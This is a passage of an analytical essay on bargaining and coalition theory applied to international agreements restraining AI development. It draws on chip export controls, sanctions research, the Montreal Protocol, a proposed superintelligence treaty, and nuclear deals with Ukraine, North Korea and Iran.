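Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, studied a firm that bargains with two groups of workers. Before the talks, the groups choose to organise jointly if they are substitutes, meaning the firm could use one in place of the other, and separately if they are complements, meaning the firm needs both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm earns 10 with both groups at work. A group that bargains separately gets half of what it adds when the other is already working. If the firm could earn 8 with only one group, each adds 2 and gets 1, so together they get 2. A joint union could stop all production, so it would get half of 10, or 5. But if the firm could earn only 4 with one group, each adds 6 and gets 3. Together they get 6, more than the 5 a joint union would get, because each group alone can stop most of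 the work.

The same reasoning applies to states that withhold goods from a rival. Nvidia and AMD design competing AI chips, so a boycott by either company alone would achieve little. But both are American, so a single US regulation can stop both from selling to the rival. TSMC in Taiwan usually manufactures the best chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States could replace only part of TSMC's output, so Taiwan could deny the rival most advanced manufacturing by itself.

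Chip factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, so the Netherlands can deny them to a rival on its own. The United States probably can too, because the machines contain American parts and American export law covers some foreign products made with American technology.

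Other tools are easier to replace. Nikon and Canon in Japan make older types of lithography machine, and Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in equipment for etching and coating silicon. A Chinese factory that can't buy from one country can often buy from another, so the governments have to block sales together.

Investment is even easier to replace, since a Chinese AI company that loses American investors can look for money in China or the Gulf. But Washington can cut a company off from dollar payments without other countries' help, because much international trade passes through banks that need access to the American financial system.

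A state can also be the only supplier of a good that customers can use in many places. Chinese firms that rented American chips in Malaysian data centers could have moved to Indonesia or Brazil, so a promise from Malaysia alone would have achieved little. Washington's November 2026 rule covered several of these countries at once by licensing the chips instead of negotiating with each host.

### Allies in the market-opening example

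In the market-opening example, A's threat to cut off a product, at a cost of 2 to B and 1 to A, lowered the price of B's restraint from 0.95 to 0.875. Now suppose that a third country would sell B most of what A withholds, so B would lose only 0.5. The formula gives

x = (38 + 5 − 2) ÷ 40 = 1.025,

which means a complete opening, since x can't exceed 1.

| A's threat | Cost to B | Cost to A | Price (x) | A's gain | B's gain |
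|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 2.75 |
| With backfilling | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| With allies aboard | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 2.5 | 2.375 |

A gains 2.2 if it makes no threat, 2.0 if it makes a threat that is weakened by backfilling, and 2.5 if the third country cooperates with the threat. If A were already committed to the threat, it could therefore pay up to 0.5 for the third country's cooperation. If A could still drop the threat, it shouldn't pay more than 0.3. A government that has already imposed export controls, and would find it embarrassing to lift them, may pay more for allied help than the help is worth.

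These limits apply if A pays the ally before it negotiates with B. If A owes the money only when B signs, the payment reduces A's gain from a deal, and under the Nash solution B bears half of it by getting a smaller market opening. A could then afford to pay the ally twice as much. But the ally would have to accept the risk that the talks fail, in which case it would have to give up its sales to B and would get no payment.

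B can bid for the third country too. A leak that moves the price from 0.875 to 1 is worth 0.625 to B, while preventing it is worth only 0.5 to A. If both gains were measured in the same money, B could outbid A. If two outside countries could each replace A's product, A would have to keep both on its side, while B would need only one. A coalition of substitute suppliers is therefore unlikely to hold if its members care only about payment. They also have to want B's restraint, or depend on A for something B can't offer, such as military protection.

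Allies can also add to the offer. When B lost 6 from restraint, access to A's market was worth only 5 to B, so A couldn't secure a deal alone. If allies opened their own markets by an amount worth 2 to B, the package would be worth 7 to B, for a net gain of 1, and A would gain 2. The allies would have a reason to contribute if they also feared what B might build.

### When acting as one weakens a group

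The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that joining a coalition can leave a bargainer worse off. Suppose an agreement needs the consent of the United States, an ally and China. If the three are equally placed and divide its benefits equally, the two allies get two-thirds between them. If the allies appoint a single negotiator, the benefits are divided between two parties instead of three, and the allies' combined share falls to half.

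Chae and Heidhues show in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that forming a coalition can be a disadvantage in "pure bargaining", where nothing can go ahead unless everyone agrees. In other kinds of bargaining, forming a coalition can help. A trade threat is one of these other kinds when suppliers can replace each other, because B can do business with some of them and refuse the rest.

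The Harsanyi paradox is that players can do worse by bargaining as a unit than by bargaining separately. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, adopts the explanation that members who merge give up their separate rights to make proposals. In one of the paper's examples, two players each expect about 1.14 if they bargain separately, but about 1.13 if they merge and have the same chance to propose as their single opponent. If the merged unit proposes twice as often as the opponent because it has two members, each member gets about 1.17 and the paradox disappears.

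Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c raised to a constant power, α. Against a single opponent, a pair that is dividing a fixed sum gets

2^α ÷ (2^α + 1).

If α is 0, size doesn't count and the pair gets half. If α is 1, the pair keeps the two-thirds its members would have got separately. We can't tell from the mathematics which value suits governments. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo modelled treaty ratification and found that a group's total share rose with the size of the majority it needed to ratify a deal, but didn't depend on the size of the group.

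The paradox also depends on the coalition acting as a single player. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which two cautious players would together receive half of a sum if they bargained separately, but only a third if one player represented both. They can avoid this loss by bargaining individually under a contract for sharing the proceeds. A suitable contract can even make one of them a tougher negotiator and raise their combined share to two-thirds, though one partner may end up no better off than without the coalition.

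In AI negotiations, allies should therefore coordinate what they refuse to sell but be cautious about giving up their right to consent separately to a deal. If a restraint deal needed Dutch consent because it covered ASML's machines, the Dutch government could ask for a concession of its own. The United States might prefer to negotiate for both countries, but the allies could then get less in total.

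### Vetoes inside an alliance

Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Alliances and negotiations*, found that alliances bargain more aggressively if they need unanimity to approve an offer than if a majority can decide. Under unanimity, the outcome resembles one in which the most reluctant member negotiates for the alliance, which helps when that member is holding out for better terms. But in an earlier version of the paper (2000), they also found that guaranteeing every member a minimum benefit can produce a worse agreement than having no such safeguard.

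Needing everyone's approval also makes failure more likely when the other side doesn't know how much each country values the deal. In *Hanging Together or Hanged Separately* (Konrad and Cusack 2014), an outsider offers each of two countries a concession at a price, knowing only that each values its concession somewhere between 0 and 1. If the countries decide separately, the outsider asks each for 0.5, and each accepts half the time. If they have to accept or refuse together, and their valuations are unrelated, the outsider lowers the price from 0.5 to 1/3.

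Each country's expected gain then rises from 0.125 to about 0.148. But both accept only 44 percent of the time, and the total gain to all three parties falls from 0.75 to about 0.59. The benefit to the two countries disappears if they always value their concessions equally, because the outsider then asks for 0.5 again. A veto therefore helps allies with different interests, as long as they can tolerate losing some agreements.

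A rival can exploit the same rule. If an alliance needs unanimity to impose a penalty, the rival can block it by winning over one government. The European Union usually needs unanimity for foreign-policy sanctions, which gives its most reluctant member a lot of influence. If an alliance needs unanimity to lift a penalty, a single hardline member can keep it in place even after the rival has done what the others asked, so the rival may doubt that it can ever earn relief.

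### Whether joint sanctions work better

Researchers long had trouble showing that coalitions help. Statistical studies of a widely used set of sanctions cases compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott repeatedly found that a state acting alone was more likely to succeed than a coalition. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, note that multilateral sanctions can be expected to do more economic damage than unilateral ones but often do less to change the target's policy.

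Later estimates support the claim that coalition sanctions do more economic damage than one state's sanctions. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2015) studied 67 sanctioned countries and found that United Nations sanctions reduced annual growth in GDP per person by more than 2 percentage points, with effects lasting ten years. American sanctions reduced it by 0.75 to 1 point for seven years. The UN often sanctions countries at war, so some of that gap may come from the wars.

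Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines how a state gets others to join it in imposing sanctions. She analysed about a hundred cases since the Second World War and then studied several closely. Governments cooperated more when the leading state accepted heavy costs and when an international institution had called for sanctions. During the Falklands War of 1982, members of the European Community banned imports from Argentina to support Britain while they were also arguing with Britain over farm prices and its budget contribution. Martin argues that the link between the sanctions and these disputes helped Britain keep most members' support.

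The United States failed to get similar help that year. The Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, even though American farmers were selling grain to the Soviet Union. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within months. Allies are less willing to give up sales to a rival when the country asking them to do so is still profiting from its own sales there.

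Daniel Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, asked why cooperation on sanctions so often seemed to backfire. He considered two explanations, that a coalition bargains badly with its target and that its members drift back to trading, and found more support for the second. Cooperation helped when an international organisation supported it. Without that support, members tended to go back on their promises, and a target that expects this can wait. In the market-opening example, B would lose 2 from a lasting cut-off, but if it expects A's allies to resume sales within months, it will bargain as if it stood to lose much less.

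New data then weakened the original puzzle. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) repeated the comparison with a dataset that includes threats states never carried out, and found that coalitions succeeded more often. The advantage held when coalitions made a single demand, or made several with an international institution coordinating them. This is likely because a target facing many demands can give one coalition member what it wants and leave the others with nothing.

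*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) extended the dataset from 888 cases to 1,412. Coalitions succeeded in 51 percent of cases and single states in 31 percent, where success means that the target at least partly gave in. If negotiated settlements also count, 262 of 576 successes came before anyone imposed sanctions, so leaving out threats can mislead.

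Adding allies may not be what caused the 20-point difference. Governments may join a coalition because the demand is modest or the target looks weak, and such cases would be easier anyway. Almost half of the cases are purely trade disputes, and China was the target in only 3.2 percent, or about 45. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Kobayashi, Heinrich and colleagues tried many statistical models on the same data and found that severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were each consistently associated with success. For a coalition that wants AI restraint, this suggests settling on one clear demand and giving a permanent body the job of keeping members to it.

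### Why countries stay out, and how a club can draw them in

A coalition's members bear the burden of acting, while outsiders often share the benefit. Economists have studied this problem most closely in environmental treaties. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyzes which treaties would survive if any country could leave whenever it liked.

Suppose ten countries can each restrain a dangerous activity. A country that does so loses 2.5, and every country, itself included, gains 1, so no country acts alone. If three countries agree to act together, each has a net gain of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. None of them leaves, because the remaining two would then lose 0.5 each by continuing, so the agreement would collapse.

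A fourth member would raise everyone's gain by 1, but it would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, and it gets the full 3 by staying out. So the agreement stops at three members, who gain 0.5 each, though all ten would gain 7.5 each if they all joined.

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) considered whether members could pay others to join. In this example they can afford to, because a fourth country needs 1.5 to make up for what it loses by joining, and the first three gain 3 between them when it joins. If they share the cost, each ends up with 1. But each could now get 3 by leaving, since the other three would still have a reason to continue. The payments therefore enlarge the coalition only if the original members have committed to staying.

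An outsider gives up 1.5 by joining, so it will join if the penalty for staying out is above 1.5. If each member imposes a trade penalty of 0.2 on every outsider, three members impose only 0.6 in total, and nobody joins. Eight members impose 1.6, so the other two join, and once all ten are inside, nobody wants to leave. A treaty may therefore need a rule that it takes effect only when enough countries have signed.

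William Nordhaus tested such penalties in *Climate Clubs* (2015), using an economic model that divides the world into 15 regions. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, he found no stable club that cut emissions much. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all regions. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff was not enough for full participation.

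In Nordhaus's model, the tariff worked when restraint cost fairly little. A cap on AI might cost a leading state much more, relative to its trade, than a $25 carbon price would. Nordhaus also assumed that international law would allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but China has already shown with its rare-earth controls that it can retaliate.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, combined trade penalties with payments. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

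Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its original terms would have halved industrial countries' use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. At least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had to ratify it before it could take effect, which it did in January 1989.

The negotiators worried that CFC factories would move to countries that hadn't signed, so they required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990. Members later also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member left outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers, as in the ten-country example. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, joined in 1992, probably in part because of these restrictions.

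Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join. Both used few CFCs compared with the United States or Europe but expected to make far more refrigerators as their people grew richer. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes, whose patents mostly belonged to Western companies.

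The two countries had leverage because their future production could have undone much of what others achieved. The United States at first opposed a new fund, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate negotiations, but it dropped its opposition shortly before a June 1990 meeting in London.

At that meeting, governments agreed to end all use of the main CFCs and to create the Multilateral Fund, which would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. Seven industrial and seven developing countries would govern it, and decisions would need a majority in each group.

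In the London amendment, the parties also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out their CFC production. Every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol by 2009.

The effects of the payments and the trade penalties are hard to separate. China and India had known about the penalties since 1987 and joined only after governments promised the money, so the penalties alone were apparently not enough. But the penalties were just starting to take effect in 1990, and both countries may have joined partly to protect their future exports. Their choice fits Mehta's finding from nuclear programmes that threats work better when combined with rewards.

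The protocol had an easier task than an AI deal would. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain more than $1 trillion by cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, at a cost of about $21 billion. In the earlier notation, G was far larger than C. DuPont and other chemical companies also expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies would have no obvious safe substitute for superintelligence to sell, though they could continue to sell weaker models.

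One or two countries that ignored the Montreal Protocol would have done damage roughly in proportion to the CFCs they used. A single country outside an AI agreement might build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. An AI coalition would therefore need to include, or cut off, almost every country able to train such a system.

### Dutch and Japanese chip controls

The closest thing to a coalition in AI is the group of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The United States acted alone in October 2022, and American manufacturers objected that foreign competitors could take their customers. By January 2023 it had persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to impose similar controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands, which had kept EUV machines out of China since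 2019, extended its controls to some of ASML's next most advanced machines in September 2023, to older models a year later, and to more measuring equipment in April 2025.

Restricting sales to China was expensive for the allies. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, partly because Chinese companies bought what they could before the rules tightened. Washington offered no cash in return, but when it extended its own controls to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had suitable controls of their own. So the allies kept control over their companies' licences, and Washington got most of what it wanted without giving up anything it already had.

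The coalition's restrictions have gaps. In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest American, Japanese and Dutch manufacturers, 66 percent more than in 2022. Much of this was legal. The three countries' rules differed, so Japanese and Dutch companies could sell to some Chinese firms that American companies had to refuse. When several countries make the same equipment, this is the backfilling case in the table above.

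China has also put pressure on individual members. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it restricted chipmaking equipment further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses, after Japan's prime minister had suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. The last two disputes were not about chipmaking machines, but both governments learned from them how much economic harm China could do.

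Martin's findings suggest that Washington made its allies' position harder when it approved H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A Dutch minister who had asked ASML to give up Chinese customers could reasonably wonder why Nvidia didn't have to. The three governments' controls may slow Chinese chipmaking, but the coalition has not yet used them to bargain for restraint, because it hasn't told Beijing what limit on AI would get them relaxed.

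### A coalition led by both rivals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, has proposed a coalition that includes China. Under the agreement set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, the United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. They could later admit other countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI.

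The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. By 2025, companies had already released some models slightly over the 10^24 limit. Chips with more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could make the limits on computation useless.

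MIRI estimates that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did, so the two have to bring in everyone else. Under the draft agreement, members would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions where those weren't enough. Members would also control exports of AI chips and the materials and machines needed to make them.

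The theory of substitutes partly supports this plan. A country that lost access to either American or Chinese models could turn to the other. If Washington and Beijing both refused access, most countries would have no comparable alternative. MIRI is probably right that the two together could attract or pressure nearly everyone else. But the plan assumes China has already accepted restraint, so it doesn't explain how to persuade China.

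MIRI wants the council to have few members so that it can change the rules quickly, but other countries would then have to accept limits set by two governments that already lead in AI. They might see the agreement as a way to keep them behind. China and India refused the original Montreal Protocol over a similar complaint, and joined after getting money and a share in running the fund that provided it. An AI coalition might have to offer India or the Gulf states something comparable.

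### Whether middle powers could move both countries

Some proposals start with the countries that MIRI would bring in later. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together instead of competing for the favour of the great powers. His speech was mostly about trade and security, but *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It proposes that middle powers agree to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence, using trade restrictions among other means of pressure.

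In theory, these countries have a lot of leverage. ASML's machines need mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Japan makes many of the chemicals that chip factories use, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI processors. TSMC manufactures the processors. Production needs all of these, so in principle any one of the countries could seriously disrupt it alone.

Countries that supply different essential inputs would have a reason to act together, because Washington or Beijing could punish a single country severely but would find it harder to punish six. Their coalition would also be harder to break up than a group of toolmakers selling similar machines, where a rival needs only one member to defect. A rival that needs lenses, memory and manufacturing has to win back every country that supplies them. The members would lose this advantage if they agreed to act only unanimously.

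A cut-off would hurt the United States much more than China, though, and Beijing might welcome it. American companies depend on Taiwanese manufacturing, Korean memory and new Dutch machines. China already does without EUV machines and has trouble obtaining the other goods. Unless the middle powers could also put pressure on China, they would reduce the American lead without getting Chinese restraint.

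The middle powers would most likely exert pressure through access to their markets. The European Union alone imported more than €500 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. But Nordhaus's results suggest that a small tariff would secure only fairly undemanding restraint, and a large one would invite China to retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. The middle powers would also have to resist offers made to individual members. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and would probably not join a campaign against it.

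They also have less time to act than their position suggests. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has. Stopping machine repairs and memory deliveries would have an effect sooner, but companies could still use the chips already in their data centers. AI might advance a long way before a shortage forced either government to negotiate.

Middle powers that cooperate might achieve more by making a deal attractive. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider two cable television companies, each negotiating with a different broadcaster. Merging can strengthen their bargaining position even though their markets are independent. While the merged company bargains with one broadcaster, it can count on its agreement with the other, so it has less to fear from a breakdown. The two companies also share the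 risk.

A bloc of middle powers could similarly negotiate separate agreements with Washington and Beijing, and rely on one if talks over the other went badly. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of talks would affect each other. Washington might punish the bloc for a technology agreement with Beijing, or Beijing might punish it for one with Washington.

The bloc could ask both governments for the same modest measures, such as outside testing of advanced models and access for neutral inspectors. Inspectors from a country that neither side controls might make each government more confident that the other will comply, while exposing fewer secrets to its main rival. Middle powers could also host monitored data centers and offer market access to support a deal whose burdens neither superpower would take on alone. They probably couldn't force a cap on both countries, but if Washington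 and Beijing already wanted one, middle powers could make it less burdensome and easier to trust.

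## Keeping both sides to the exchange after signing

In the market-opening example, A opens 95 percent of its market and B restrains its AI development, so A gains 2.2 and B gains 2.75. Once they have signed, each could do better by cheating. A would gain 6 if it closed its market again while B kept its promise, and B would gain 4.75 if it secretly resumed development while A's market stayed open. No court can force either government to keep its promise, so each will comply only if it would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

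A government can also reverse some promises faster than others. Washington can raise a tariff again within days. A company that secretly resumes training may need months to build a better model, but it will keep that model even if its country loses the trade concession. If the other state discovers the cheating late, it can withdraw the concession but may still be behind in AI. The restrained state takes a risk too, because if it holds back for two years and its partner then raises tariffs, it can restart its AI programme but can't recover the two years.

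### A long future helps compliance but slows agreement

Governments keep many agreements because they expect to go on dealing with each other. A government that cheats gains until the other side notices and stops cooperating, and then it loses the benefits of further cooperation.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this reasoning in two phases. First, two states choose between two agreements, each state holding out for the one it prefers. When one gives in, they start to cooperate, and either can then cheat for a while before the other notices. Once the other notices, cooperation ends for good. An agreement is easier to enforce if the states care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from it, or lose more when cooperation breaks down.

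Dividing the benefits evenly also helps keep both states in the agreement, because a state with a poor deal has less to lose by breaking it. If a government uses all its leverage to push the rival's gain close to zero, the rival may soon abandon the agreement.

But a long future also gives states a reason to hold out. If an agreement will last for decades, slightly better terms are worth a lot, and a few months of delay cost little by comparison. Suppose the agreement yields a total benefit of 1 a year. State 1 would get x of it under the terms it prefers and y under the terms state 2 prefers. If the states don't settle at once, the expected delay in Fearon's model is

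(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]),

where r is the rate at which both discount the future, and c1 and c2 are their yearly costs of having no agreement. If x is 0.6, y is 0.4 and both costs are 1, a discount rate of 10 percent a year gives a delay of about nine months. At 5 percent the delay is about seventeen months.

In Fearon's model, states also settle sooner when they expect the benefits of cooperation to end sooner. A two-year limit on AI training should therefore be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one, which matters when the technology is changing fast. But a state nearing the end of a two-year deal has less reason to comply, because it has little future cooperation to lose unless it expects a renewal.

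Governments that think no agreement could be enforced have no reason to bargain seriously. That may be part of why Washington and Beijing have discussed an incident channel but not a cap, though the American government doesn't currently want one anyway.

### Using one agreement to enforce another

Under enforcement linkage, a breach on one issue ends cooperation on another. This can sustain an agreement that would fail on its own, as these invented numbers illustrate.

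| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value of the future cooperation lost | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint alone | 5 | 4 | No |
| Trade alone | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Both, if any breach ends both | 7 | 8 | Yes |

The trade agreement would hold even if the gain from cheating on it rose by up to 2, and only 1 of that is needed to sustain restraint. Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* calls this surplus "slack enforcement power". *Linkage Politics* extends the same logic to domestic politics, where a leader who breaks an international promise may also lose cooperation at home.

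The linked test compares 8 with the gain from cheating on both issues, because a state that expects to lose both kinds of cooperation if it cheats on either might as well cheat on both and collect both gains (Limão 2002, *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*).

A secret cheater keeps its trade promises, because raising tariffs would attract attention, and cheats only on restraint. It gains 5 by cheating and loses 8 if inspectors catch it, so it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 5/8, or 62.5 percent. Without linkage it would lose only 4, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

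If inspectors had only a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating, the cooperation at stake would have to be worth 10, so trade would have to be worth 6 instead of 4. A larger side concession can therefore make up for weaker inspections, provided the giver delivers it over time.

The punishment also has to be believable. A government that finds one undeclared server room probably won't end all trade over it, and a rival that knows this can commit many small breaches. A deal can reduce this problem by setting smaller penalties for smaller breaches and ending all trade only over a serious one.

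Sometimes linkage only moves enforcement power from one issue to the other. Suppose the two states had already agreed on deeper tariff cuts, where cheating would gain a state 5 and forfeit 5. The states can just enforce those cuts on their own. If they link the cuts to restraint, the package fails, because cheating on both would gain 10 and forfeit only 9. They can save the package by returning to the shallower cuts in the table, but then they give up some trade in exchange for restraint. Limão finds that this trade-off is unavoidable when governments already cooperate as far as they can enforce and the two policies don't affect each other's value.

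Linkage adds enforcement power if a government gains less from cheating on both issues together than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each separately. In one of Limão's examples, the issues are car tariffs and pollution standards. A government that raises its car tariff increases domestic car production and therefore pollution, so it gains less from also relaxing its pollution rules. If a government in the table gained 6 instead of 7 from cheating on both issues, the package would be more secure.

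With AI chips the effect would probably be the opposite. A state that breaks a limit on training gains more if it has also expelled the inspectors from data centers full of imported chips. If doing both gained 9, the package would fail even though the separate gains added up to only 7. Spagnolo suggests that governments in this position may do better to give each issue to its own independent national agency than to link the two.

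### Staging, escrow, automatic penalties and exit

Staged delivery limits what a cheater can take before the other side stops. If A gives B a concession worth 5 all at once, B can keep the 5 and resume development. If A delivers it in ten yearly steps, B gets 0.5 a year and loses the rest when A detects the breach. B's incentive to comply weakens as the last step approaches. A benefit that continues as long as the restraint does, such as yearly market access, therefore works better than a fixed total. Staging does little to deter a breach that could be decisive by itself.

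Escrow solves a different problem, which is that neither side wants to go first. In January 1981 the United States and Iran used it to end the hostage crisis in Tehran. Washington moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England held by Algeria's central bank. When Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money, most of which went to repay or cover Iran's debts. Escrow suited this deal because the hostages' departure was a single, visible event. AI restraint would go on for years, so the escrow holder would have to release money in instalments as inspectors reported compliance.

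An automatic penalty keeps a cheater's friends from blocking the punishment, and a coalition doesn't have to agree again after every breach. For example, tariff cuts could expire every six months unless inspectors certified compliance at the data centers. Someone still has to judge whether a breach occurred, and will come under heavy pressure.

Exit clauses give a government that no longer wants the deal an alternative to cheating secretly. Many arms control treaties let a member leave after three or six months' notice, which gives the others time to prepare. In an AI deal, the notice period would have to be longer than the other side needs to restart its own development, and inspections would have to continue throughout. The departing state should also lose any concession it hasn't yet used up. Otherwise it could collect the concession and then leave legally.

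### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons. Russia and the United States wanted the warheads moved to Russia. Ukraine's leaders wanted compensation for the uranium in them, help with dismantling the missiles, and protection from Russia.

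The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine reached a deal in January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send Russia at least 200 warheads within ten months, and Russia agreed to send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the fuel and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. That December, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. American negotiators called these promises "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they didn't want to commit the United States to defending Ukraine.

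The exchange of warheads for fuel went well, since each side could slow its deliveries if the other did. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. The security promise had to last indefinitely, but Ukraine now had nothing left to withhold if the promise was broken.

Russia was the first to break its commitments under the Budapest Memorandum, when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2014 Ukraine requested the consultations that the memorandum provided for. The American and British foreign ministers met Ukraine's, but Russia's didn't join them. Russia could also veto any action by the UN Security Council, and Ukraine couldn't take back the warheads it had given up. The United States and Britain could impose sanctions on Russia and later send weapons to Ukraine, but the memorandum didn't oblige them to do either.

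It isn't clear that keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine, which lacked control of them and badly needed Western support. But a state that permanently gives up a capability in exchange for a lasting promise depends on the promiser's goodwill. A pause in AI development is easier to accept because a state that stops training models can start again if its partner breaks the deal.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

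In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its small reactor at Yongbyon, its plant for extracting plutonium, and the construction of two larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze. In return, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. The United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States and North Korea also promised to move towards normal political and economic relations.

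The negotiators divided the deal into stages. North Korea had to accept full inspections before it received the key nuclear components for the new reactors, and it would dismantle its old facilities only as the new ones neared completion. This protected the United States from giving too much too soon, but it also left North Korea's old facilities and about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium inside the country for years.

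The United States soon fell behind schedule. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, some oil arrived late, and Washington lifted few sanctions before 2000. The consortium didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea had meanwhile begun buying equipment for enriching uranium, probably in the late 1990s, with help from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. That gave it a second route to a bomb, which the inspectors at Yongbyon couldn't see.

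American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. They said the North Koreans admitted to it, but North Korea later denied making the admission. The consortium then stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea was the first to break a central promise, although the United States had been late in keeping its own and was the first to stop deliveries openly.

The consortium could withhold future oil and the unfinished reactors, on which it had spent about $1.5 billion, but it couldn't recover the oil already burned. North Korea could take back much more of what it had given. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced a month later that it was leaving the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had to wait only one more day because it had suspended its 1993 notice one day before the deadline. It extracted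 enough plutonium for several bombs from the stored rods and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The freeze still delayed the programme by about eight years. The two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never operated. Leaving idle chips in the country that owned them would weaken an AI deal in a similar way to how the stored fuel rods weakened the freeze, but restarting a data center takes much less time than extracting plutonium.

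### The Iran nuclear deal and the return of UN sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other side would lift nuclear sanctions. Iran first removed centrifuges and shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia, and the main sanctions relief followed in January 2016.

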